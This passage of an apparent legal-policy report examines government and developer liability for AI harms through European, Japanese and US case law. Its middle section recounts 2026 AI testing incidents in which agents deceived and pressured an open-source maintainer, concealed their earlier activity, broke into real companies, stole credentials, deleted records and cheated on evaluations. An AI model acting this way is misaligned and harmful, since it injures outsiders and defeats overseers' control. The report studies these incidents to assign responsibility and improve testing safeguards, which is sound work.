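The family's claim would depend heavily on what officials knew. If a tester skipped an exercise and nobody suspected a problem, the case would have little in common with *Öneryıldız*, where officials had held a written warning for almost two years. The family would have a better claim if AISI had found the danger and ministers had done nothing for years. Even then, the family would have to explain why the state owed protection to this patient in particular. The Italian applicants lived in places that the government had listed as polluted, whereas a criminal with a hacking model could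 attack almost any hospital.

For the family, the Convention's one great advantage over negligence law is that it binds the state as a whole. The government cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that AISI has no power to block a release, because the state's duty to protect life includes a duty to make adequate laws. However, a British court could not award damages for the missing law, because the Human Rights Act 1998 does not make it unlawful to fail to propose or pass legislation. The family would have to take that complaint to Strasbourg.

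Causation is also easier to establish. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), a domestic violence case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome. The 34 per cent chance of saving the patient in the American example was too low for a negligence claim, but it could well count as a real prospect.

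The government's best defence would be that it had discretion over how to respond, and chose to strengthen hospital networks and warn their managers instead of licensing models. A court would probably accept that choice if the government had acted promptly and seriously. The Convention is therefore much more likely to help victims of long inaction over a known danger than victims of one careless review.

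### Suing the European Commission

Suppose the hospital is in Munich and the AI Office had the power to demand a test of the model but never did. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. The family could therefore sue the Commission, which houses the AI Office, in the EU's courts.

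A similar rule covers national governments. In *Francovich* (1991), Italian workers had lost wages when their employers became insolvent. An EU directive required member states to guarantee such wages, but Italy had not put it into law. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a member state must compensate people for losses caused by its breach of EU law.

Later cases brought the conditions for the two kinds of claim into line. The claimant must show that:

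1. the institution or government broke a rule intended to confer rights on individuals;
2. the breach was sufficiently serious; and
3. the breach directly caused the damage.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. If it had little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough. The AI Act mostly lets the Commission decide whether to use its powers over general-purpose models, so the family would have to prove manifest and grave disregard.

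A rule can protect people without giving them a right to sue. This was the problem for Peter Paul and two other depositors at BVH, a German bank that collapsed in 1997. BVH did not belong to a deposit guarantee scheme, although an EU directive required Germany to ensure that depositors had that protection. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *Arrêt de la Cour dans l'affaire C-222/02*, a German court awarded each of the three €20,000, the amount the directive guaranteed. They sued Germany for the rest of their losses, arguing that officials had supervised the bank badly.

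That claim failed in *Peter Paul, Cornelia Sonnen-Lütte, Christel Mörkens v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2004). EU banking directives required national authorities to supervise banks, partly for the benefit of depositors. But the European Court of Justice held that the directives did not give depositors a right to proper supervision, or to compensation for poor supervision. The depositors could enforce their right to a specific sum, €20,000, but not the authorities' general duty to supervise banks.

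### Does the AI Act give victims rights?

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models look more like the rules on bank supervision than the deposit guarantee. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission enforces these duties. Articles 91 to 93 do not guarantee members of the public that the Commission will test a particular model or withdraw a dangerous one.

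The Act gives some people specific rights. Someone affected by certain decisions made with a high-risk AI system can demand an explanation, and a company that builds on another's general-purpose model can complain about it to the AI Office. Legislators could have given victims a similar right to insist on supervision but did not.

The family could reply that the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and that physical injury deserves more protection than a lost deposit. A 2022 judgment by the European Court of Justice weakens that argument. A Paris resident who blamed air pollution for his ill health had sued France for breaching EU air-quality limits. The court ruled that the limits protected the health of the general public and did not entitle individuals to compensation from the state.

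A claim under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would have a better chance. The Charter binds the Commission and protects the right to life in much the same way as the Convention. In *Ledra Advertising* (2016), bank depositors in Cyprus argued that the Commission had violated their Charter right to property. They lost, but the judges accepted that the Commission could be liable for such a violation. The Munich family could argue that the AI Office violated the patient's right to life by ignoring a specific, deadly danger that it had the power to reduce. No court has yet tested this argument against the AI Office, and it would not help a bank that had lost only money.

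Member states face less risk of liability under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, because only the Commission has the power to enforce them. A national testing body that examines models voluntarily mainly faces claims under its own country's law.

### Wirecard and defensible mistakes

German official liability law would be no easier for the family if courts treated AI testers like financial supervisors. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. An investor sued the financial supervisor, BaFin, for €64,833.75 on behalf of himself and his wife, under German law and EU state liability rules.

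The claim failed. The Bundesgerichtshof (2024), Germany's highest civil court, found BaFin's measures between April 2015 and June 2020 *vertretbar*, or defensible. Under that standard, judges ask whether a decision was defensible on the information available at the time, so a supervisor can be wrong without being liable. This keeps officials from being judged in hindsight, but it also protects some poor decisions.

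Courts have also rejected claims over BaFin's 2019 ban on short selling Wirecard shares, or betting that their price would fall. LG Traunstein's *Endurteil v. 07.08.2024* (2024) dismissed one such claim. OLG Stuttgart's *Keine Amtshaftung wegen Wirecard-Leerverkaufsverbot* (2025), an appeal court ruling, rejected another, partly because BaFin by statute performs its tasks only in the public interest, and so not for individual investors.

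A legislature could put the same sentence into a law on AI testing. That would make ordinary compensation claims much harder but could not remove a country's duties under the Convention.

### Japan's asbestos rulings

Japanese law, unlike English law in most cases, does not require victims to show that officials made their situation worse. Under the State Redress Act, the state must compensate people if an official exercising public authority unlawfully harms them, whether intentionally or negligently. Failing to use a regulatory power is unlawful if it is "extremely unreasonable" in the circumstances, given the nature of the power and the purpose of the law that grants it.

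That is a demanding standard, but victims have met it several times. In *2001 (Ju) 1760* (2004), the Supreme Court of Japan held the state liable for failing to use its mine safety powers to prevent lung disease among coal miners. Later that year, in *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*, it held the state and a prefecture liable for not restricting the chemical factory wastewater that caused mercury poisoning at Minamata.

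In the Sennan district near Osaka, workers in asbestos mills inhaled dust that gave them cancer and other lung diseases. Officials had issued guidelines on removing the dust but had not made them compulsory. In October 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the state should have required extraction equipment by 1958, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Historic Asbestos Ruling by Japanese Supreme Court*. The state was liable only until 1971, when compulsory rules came in. The state had to pay ¥330 million, and the court sent 22 people's cases back to a lower court, The Japan Times reported in *Asbestos victims deserve relief* (2014).

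The Sennan ruling is a problem for governments that rely on voluntary AI safety measures. If officials know of a serious danger and have the power to require a remedy, recommending the remedy may not be an adequate defence.

A second asbestos ruling, the Supreme Court of Japan's *2018 (Ju) 1447* (2021), concerned people who worked inside buildings under construction. The court held that the state should have ensured from October 1975 that asbestos products and building sites carried proper warnings, and should have required employers to make workers wear respirators. Officials knew by 1973 that asbestos caused cancer and that they needed stricter rules. They did not know how much dust these workers were inhaling, but they could have found out by measuring it, so the state's liability rested partly on what an investigation would have revealed. Three manufacturers that had failed to put warnings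 on their products were jointly liable for one-third of the losses of certain carpenters.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. Three reactors suffered severe damage and released radioactive material. Evacuees sued the state for not ordering the operator, TEPCO, to prepare for a large tsunami.

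They had strong evidence of a warning. In July 2002 a government earthquake committee estimated a 20 per cent chance that a major tsunami-producing earthquake would occur within 30 years in a zone that included the sea off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO received calculations that such an earthquake could send water 15.7 metres above sea level at the south-east of the site, where the ground was 10 metres high. TEPCO commissioned more research instead of building defences.

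In *2021(Ju)342* (2022), the Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the state by three votes to one. The majority concluded that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 warning, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to stop the tsunami it had calculated, which was much smaller than the real one. The majority did not decide whether the failure to regulate was extremely unreasonable.

| | Tsunami in TEPCO's calculations | Tsunami of 11 March 2011 |
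|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude of the earthquake | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Greatest depth of water near the main buildings | About 2.6 metres | About 5.5 metres |
| Direction from which water entered the main site | South-east | South-east and east |

The wall would have stood mainly on the south-east side, so a lot of water would probably have entered anyway. A lower court had presumed that regulation would have prevented the accident unless the state proved otherwise, but the majority rejected that presumption.

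This reasoning can reward a negligent regulator when a disaster turns out to be worse than the one it ignored. Justice Kusano, who agreed with the result, suggested that it might be fair to hold the state liable even though the real tsunami was larger, if the smaller, predicted tsunami would have caused a similar accident. He concluded that the plant would probably have survived the smaller one, partly by luck, because the fuel from one reactor was in a storage pool that day and another reactor was drawing power through its neighbour.

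Justice Miura dissented. He argued that the minister should have ordered TEPCO to act by about July 2003, and that a sea wall alone would not have satisfied the law. Once the calculations showed that water could flood the site, he reasoned, TEPCO also needed to make the buildings that housed its emergency generators watertight. TEPCO had more than seven years to do the work, which he thought would probably have prevented the accident. He also criticised the nuclear safety agency for accepting TEPCO's reasons for discounting the 2002 warning without checking them properly. He would have held the state and TEPCO each liable for the full loss.

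The majority had found little evidence that experts before 2011 thought a sea wall would not be enough. Miura replied that the regulator and the industry should not be excused by their limited understanding, because they had not examined the danger properly. He was right that a court should ask what a careful regulator would have ordered, not what a complacent industry usually did. But it is hard to know how much of his solution would have seemed necessary before the accident, and Justice Kanno, in the majority, doubted that experts then regarded watertight buildings as a reliable defence.

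The same disagreement could arise over an AI model. Suppose a regulator with the power to order repairs learns of a jailbreak and does nothing, and a criminal later attacks a hospital using a different and stronger one. On the majority's approach, the state could argue that a repair would have blocked only the reported technique, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was designed to do. On Miura's approach, the first jailbreak showed that the safeguards could fail, so a careful regulator would also have required a second line of defence, such as closer checks on customers. A victim's family would first need to identify a power that officials should have used, and the AI law that Japan passed in 2025 lets officials investigate and advise but not block a model. The family would then need to prove that the closer checks would probably have stopped the criminal.

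The ruling left TEPCO solely responsible for just over ¥1.4 billion in damages in the four lawsuits, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO was liable without proof of fault under a special law on nuclear damage, which also provides for state help if an operator cannot cover the cost. Kanno noted that the state had already given TEPCO about ¥10 trillion in financial assistance. He thought that because nuclear power was national policy, the state should bear the largest share of helping victims, whether or not officials had been negligent. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the arrangements for AISI and CAISI include a comparable compensation scheme.

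## Who answers when the government's own test does the harm?

A government that overlooks a dangerous model can usually say that somebody else did the damage, but it loses that defence if its own test caused the harm. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive and attack real people on the internet. AISI probably owed those people a duty of care, but they would have had little to claim because the attacks failed.

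### AISI's July incident

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, asking each agent to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

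Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people online to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

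According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are only a rough guide because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

### Who decided what

AISI deliberately gave the agents an open internet connection so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic and OpenAI have some responsibility for the missing classifiers because they allowed AISI, as a trusted tester, to switch them off, but AISI chose to do so while the agents had an open connection.

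AISI also set the task, and in a number of runs it misconfigured the prompt, which misled the agent into treating the task as impossible within the intended scope. Some agents with correct instructions also misbehaved, so this error does not explain every case.

According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but set no explicit limits on their internet use. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

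In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation at AISI to test whether a clear instruction would have prevented it. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work. When they made 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real, the model still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A court could infer that a clear ban would probably have prevented the July attack. But the model broke the ban in 12 per cent of the simulated runs, so a ban is not a safe substitute for restricting the connection.

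Nobody was using tools built to watch the runs live. AISI's security team noticed the misconduct through general monitoring three days after it began.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models. It conceded that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Two disclosures on 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, gave it good reason to reconsider. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI published its own finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in a test is very different from deceiving strangers, so AISI's statement that it did not anticipate such severe behaviour is believable. It is less clear why the two disclosures did not prompt it to check what the agents could reach.

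### Detection and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July an alert showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the NCSC, as Out-Law reported.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. It had already notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Although AISI published quickly, within a week, it took six days to warn OpenAI, which is slow because a developer may have the same model running in other tests.

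AISI then searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its work. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) published its findings on the model's behaviour and concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

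Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. AISI and Anthropic worked closely together, and each had an interest in the result because AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model. AISI is therefore sharing the transcripts for review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It announced this plan in August, before agreeing on the scope with METR.

### Irregular's open connection

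Irregular is a private company that builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations from Irregular's test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

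Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could in fact reach the internet. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and it used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.

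On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. An OpenAI model had also broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site.

The accounts of what went wrong do not match. Irregular said it had made the internet available "unintentionally" and blamed "human oversight" for the clash of names, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner and said neither company had known about it. But an unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said the environment had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, someone intended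 the connection to be open. In either case, nobody made sure before the runs that both companies had the same understanding of whether the models would have internet access.

Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which promises fixes without admitting liability. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but withdrew much of that claim after concluding that the models had been reckless and biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. This could affect who pays. Whoever set up or checked the test is mainly at fault for an open connection, but the developer is responsible for a model that explains away evidence that its victims are real.

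The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. A victim may therefore never learn that there is anyone to sue.

### Creating the danger

English courts rarely impose a duty to prevent harm by others, but a public body that causes harm itself can be liable in the same way as a private person. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a street in Huddersfield knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by, Elizabeth Robinson, and fell on top of her. The UK Supreme Court held the police liable because the officers had injured her through their own actions and the risk to pedestrians was foreseeable.

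The comparison that defeated the claim in *Tindall* helps the maintainer, because no agent would have contacted the maintainer if AISI had done nothing. AISI also cannot easily blame a third party, because a model is not a legal person. Even if a court compared the agent to a human wrongdoer, AISI had far more control over it than the prison officers in *Dorset Yacht* had over the boys who escaped. AISI started the agents, chose what they could reach and shut them all down within an hour of the alert.

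The department would probably argue that AISI had behaved reasonably. AISI noted that other testers also commonly allowed internet access and disabled filters. Common practice is useful evidence for a defendant, but judges can reject a practice that does not stand up to logical scrutiny. A claimant's lawyer would ask why this evaluation lacked the fine-grained network controls that AISI said, in its August report, it already used in all its others.

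Under the Crown Proceedings Act, the claimant must also identify an employee who was personally at fault. This is complicated here because part of the failure was that nobody reconsidered an old decision. The person who approved the July set-up is the obvious candidate, but may have followed a policy that someone else wrote years earlier.

If CAISI had run the same test, the government's liability might depend on whether CAISI left the connection open deliberately or by mistake. A decision to open it for realism, after weighing the risks, looks like the kind of policy judgement that the discretionary function exception protects. Leaving it open by accident does not, although many American courts would still ask whether officials could have had a policy reason for doing so. A maintainer injured outside the United States would have no claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act in either case.

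### What could the victims claim?

Negligence law compensates people for damage, and the maintainer suffered very little of it. English courts do not award damages in negligence for wasted time or annoyance, or for distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness.

Data protection law may offer more. The Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers and probably collected personal data about them. UK data protection law binds government departments and lets people claim compensation for distress caused by unlawful use of their data. The maintainer would have to show that AISI's department was responsible for data that an agent had gathered without instructions. The department would reply that it never decided to collect the data. The maintainer could answer that the department chose to run an agent that might do so and gave it the means. No court is known to have decided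 the point, and any award for a few days of unpleasantness would probably be small.

The owner of the website that Opus 4.7 attacked has lost more. The model took data and, according to Anthropic's later account, deleted records. The owner may have had to pay investigators, restore the database and warn customers. The natural defendants are Irregular, which built the environment and chose the name, and Anthropic, which ran its model there without checking the connection.

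Even so, some of those costs may be hard to recover in negligence. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The Court of Appeal made their employer pay for the spoiled metal and the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on metal the factory could not melt during the power cut. English courts have declined to treat a database as tangible property, so a judge might decide that deleting records causes only financial loss. The owner would then need another claim, perhaps for interference with the server itself.

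An American maintainer attacked by AISI's agents would do better to sue in England than at home, because foreign governments are generally immune in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed the claim of a man in Maryland who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The exception for wrongs committed in the United States did not apply, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad.

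### Computer misuse law

If a human tester had done what these agents did, prosecutors might have charged them with hacking. Hacking offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and neither British nor American law treats an AI agent as a person.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to use a computer to get access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. AISI's staff intended the agents to attack simulated networks, which they were entitled to do. They did not know that an agent was doing anything else, so they probably committed no offence, however careless they were. The Crown generally cannot be prosecuted, although individual officials can. The Act gives victims no right to compensation.

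America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does let victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the costs of investigating and repairing the damage. But the defendant must have gained access intentionally and without authorisation, and the Act excludes claims for negligently designed software. The website owner would have to persuade a judge that telling a model to break into one company's computers counts as intending to break into another's when the model confuses the two.

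Testers face greater legal risk under both laws once they know what is happening. A tester who sees from the log that an agent has entered a real company's systems, and lets the run continue for the sake of the results, can no longer plead ignorance. This creates a perverse incentive not to watch the log, to avoid learning anything incriminating. Negligence law counters this incentive, because failing to watch is itself evidence of carelessness.

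A contract between AISI and a developer also cannot authorise access to an outside computer. The developer can allow AISI to use its model, and AISI can allow an attack on its own range, but only the owner of an outside computer can agree to an attack on it.

### What should a testing agreement settle?

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept the conditions listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced a review of similar matters, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for internet access. The table combines both companies' main points with rules on notification and payment that the July cases show are needed.

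| Term | What the parties should agree | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems, accounts and people the agent may contact, written as instructions | Tester drafts, developer checks |
| Internet access | None, unless both sides approve a written reason | Tester verifies before every evaluation |
| Monitoring | Live checks on the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic | Tester |
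| Stopping | Which events end a run at once | Either side, with a record of the reason |
| Notification | Deadlines for telling the other side, victims and authorities | Whoever discovers the incident |
| Indemnity | Who pays outsiders, and how the parties share the cost | Both, with insurance |

Anthropic now wants prompts that set the scope of a test to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the first sentence still works as an instruction, but an agent can discover that the second is false and then wonder what else is. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look for other routes. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.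 It recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using credentials that staff can quickly revoke.

Internet access is the hardest term to settle. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need it, because real attackers use the internet. If AISI tests every model offline, it may underestimate some of them. English law gives victims of that mistake almost no remedy, but gives people injured by a realistic test a much better one. A lawyer trying to protect AISI would therefore favour offline tests even where realistic ones would make the public safer. AISI opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools, so it could reduce the conflict by supplying approved tools from its own store. The store would also need careful security, because OpenAI's agents escaped through the service that supplied their software.

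A developer with the right to stop a government test could use it to end a run that was about to produce an embarrassing result. The testing agreement should let either side halt a run for safety, but both should have to keep the transcript, and AISI should be free to report what it had found by then.

Notification deadlines should protect outsiders as well as the parties. Irregular's victims had no contract with anyone involved, so they could not insist on being told. Anthropic notified them three days after identifying the first three incidents, but it had no published deadline to meet. The agreement should also require the tester to keep its logs and give victims the parts that concern them.

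Anthropic's published conditions do not mention indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. An indemnity between AISI and a developer would not stop the maintainer from suing either of them, but it would decide who finally pays. A sensible starting point is for the tester to pay for faults in the environment it controls, and for the developer to pay if it failed to disclose a dangerous tendency it knew about. On that basis, AISI would probably bear most of any loss from July. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier system cards, although its testing before release had not revealed how serious they were in Mythos 5. Without an agreement, an English court could divide the loss between AISI and the developer as it thought fair.

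Governments cannot always promise to pay for the harm their tests cause. The US Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from giving open-ended indemnities, because they may not commit money Congress has not provided. CAISI would need to cap its indemnity or get special authority from Congress. A small contractor can offer an open-ended indemnity, but without insurance it may be unable to pay a company whose database it helped destroy.

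## Does a government review reduce the developer's liability?

A government review usually reduces the developer's liability only a little. The hospital patient's family will struggle to recover anything from the government, so they will probably sue the company that built the model. The company can tell the court that government experts tested the model and raised no concerns. In most cases that is useful evidence that the company took care, but it does not defeat the claim. Legislatures can give a review more weight, and several American bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass a review.

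### Compliance as evidence

Breaking a safety regulation often goes a long way towards proving that a company was negligent, but complying with one does much less to prove that it was careful. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. English courts take a similar view. Regulations set minimum standards, often years before the accident, and the company may know of dangers that officials never considered.

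A voluntary test carries less weight still, because the developer has no fixed standard to meet. AISI's disclaimers would also help the family's lawyer.

A review can also make the developer's position worse. If the testers report a way round the safeguards and the developer releases the model without fixing it, the report proves that the developer knew of the danger. In the United States, that could justify punitive damages. The report also weakens the common defence that the company could not have foreseen how a criminal would misuse its product. OpenAI could hardly use that defence if someone hacked a hospital with GPT-6.2 Astra, given its own "Critical" rating of the model and AISI's results. It could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable. Some courts might reject the victim's claim anyway, since van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes shielded gun makers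 even from claims over foreseeable shootings.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

Most American injury claims rest on state law. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a federal approval can stop an injured person from suing. Whether it does depends mainly on the statute that authorizes the approval.

In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure stated on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter under its strictest procedure, which took about 1,200 hours per application. The federal statute on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the statute barred Riegel's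 claims, because a verdict that the design should have been safer would amount to a state requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the federal requirements.

In a 1996 case, the Court had held that the FDA's clearance of a pacemaker did not block a patient's claim against the manufacturer. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker after a much lighter check, which took about 20 hours on average and in which the agency mainly looked at whether a device was equivalent to an older one.

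Diana Levine, a musician, lost her right hand and forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that she could keep the damages she had won from the manufacturer, Wyeth. Congress had written a pre-emption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. Wyeth could also have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

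In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. It held seven to two that federal pesticide law bars claims over a missing cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without requiring one, according to Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The law firm Dechert (2026) expects the reasoning to extend to other products covered by similar statutes, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, interprets the ruling more narrowly, as applying one statute's express preemption clause. Under either interpretation, a company can rely on the ruling only if Congress has written such a clause into the statute covering its product.

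| | Did an agency approve the disputed feature? | Is there an express pre-emption clause? | Could the company improve safety without permission? | Is the claim barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter in *Riegel* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drug label in *Wyeth* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pesticide label in *Durnell* | Yes | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Model after a voluntary CAISI test | No | No | Yes | Almost certainly not |

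A voluntary CAISI test most resembles the drug label in *Wyeth*, and gives the developer an even weaker argument for reduced liability. The FDA had approved the label, whereas CAISI approves nothing. The developer can also strengthen its safeguards at any time.

A binding order could reduce the developer's liability. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court barred claims against generic drug makers because federal law prevented the makers from changing their labels on their own. If the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep a safeguard in Fable 5 unchanged, Anthropic could have made a similar argument against a claim that the safeguard should have been stronger.

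Developers might also deceive the testers. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws said a consultant had lied to the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because policing fraud on a federal agency is the agency's job. The hospital family therefore could not sue a developer simply for hiding results from CAISI. They could still sue the developer for carelessness towards the patient and offer the concealment as evidence.

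*Buckman* also makes it harder for states to reward honest developers. Michigan once protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from liability unless they had deceived the FDA. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether patients could prove the deception themselves or had to wait for the FDA to find it, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four on the question. The same dispute could arise if a state protected developers that passed a CAISI test but made an exception for those that lied to CAISI.

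If Congress passed the draft Great American AI Act, the law would pre-empt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, but not laws of general applicability, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Negligence law applies generally, so the family's claim would probably survive. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a different framework, in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers get no blanket safe harbour for severe harms. If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could release its model but would have no evaluation result to show a court.

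### Products built to government specifications

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned inside. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised a government contractor defence by five votes to four. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

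1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court drew on the discretionary function exception. If officials are immune from suit over their choice of design, a lawsuit against the contractor would let a court second-guess the same choice, and the government would pay for it through higher prices. The third condition removes a contractor's incentive to withhold information about risks.

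A developer whose model CAISI has tested would fail the first condition. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and has no particular interest in which way the hatches open. A commercial AI model is like those helicopters, even if a government department later buys access to it. The defence would fit better if the Pentagon ordered a version for military hacking, approved the removal of specific safeguards and knew the risks.

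After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress extended this protection to private sales of anti-terrorism technology through the SAFETY Act of 2002. The Act lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) give sellers of products such as baggage scanners and security services one of two levels of protection against lawsuits that follow a terrorist attack.

For the lower level, called designation, DHS considers whether the technology works and is ready to use, how much liability the seller faces, and whether the seller would withhold the technology without protection. The seller must buy the liability insurance that DHS specifies, but DHS may not require so much that its cost would unreasonably distort the product's price. After an attack, victims can sue only in federal court, cannot get punitive damages, and cannot recover more in total than the required insurance covers.

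For certification, the higher level, the seller also submits safety and hazard analyses. DHS checks that the technology performs as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. Once DHS certifies the technology, courts must presume that the *Boyle* defence applies. Victims can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told DHS.

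Suppose DHS requires $100 million of insurance and an attack causes losses of $1 billion. With a designation, the victims can recover at most 10% of their losses from the seller. With a certificate, they will probably recover nothing from the seller, and the Act does not require the government to pay the difference.

The SAFETY Act would seldom help an AI developer. It applies only if DHS determines that the event was an act of terrorism, and a ransom attack on one hospital might not count. A company selling a network defence tool built on Mythos 5 might qualify, but the seller of a general-purpose model would struggle to show that its product was anti-terrorism technology. Courts have also had little chance to interpret the Act. After the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, the venue's owner, MGM, relied on its security contractor's certificate and sued more than 1,000 victims to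 establish that they could not claim against it, but the parties settled.

### Certification in exchange for protection

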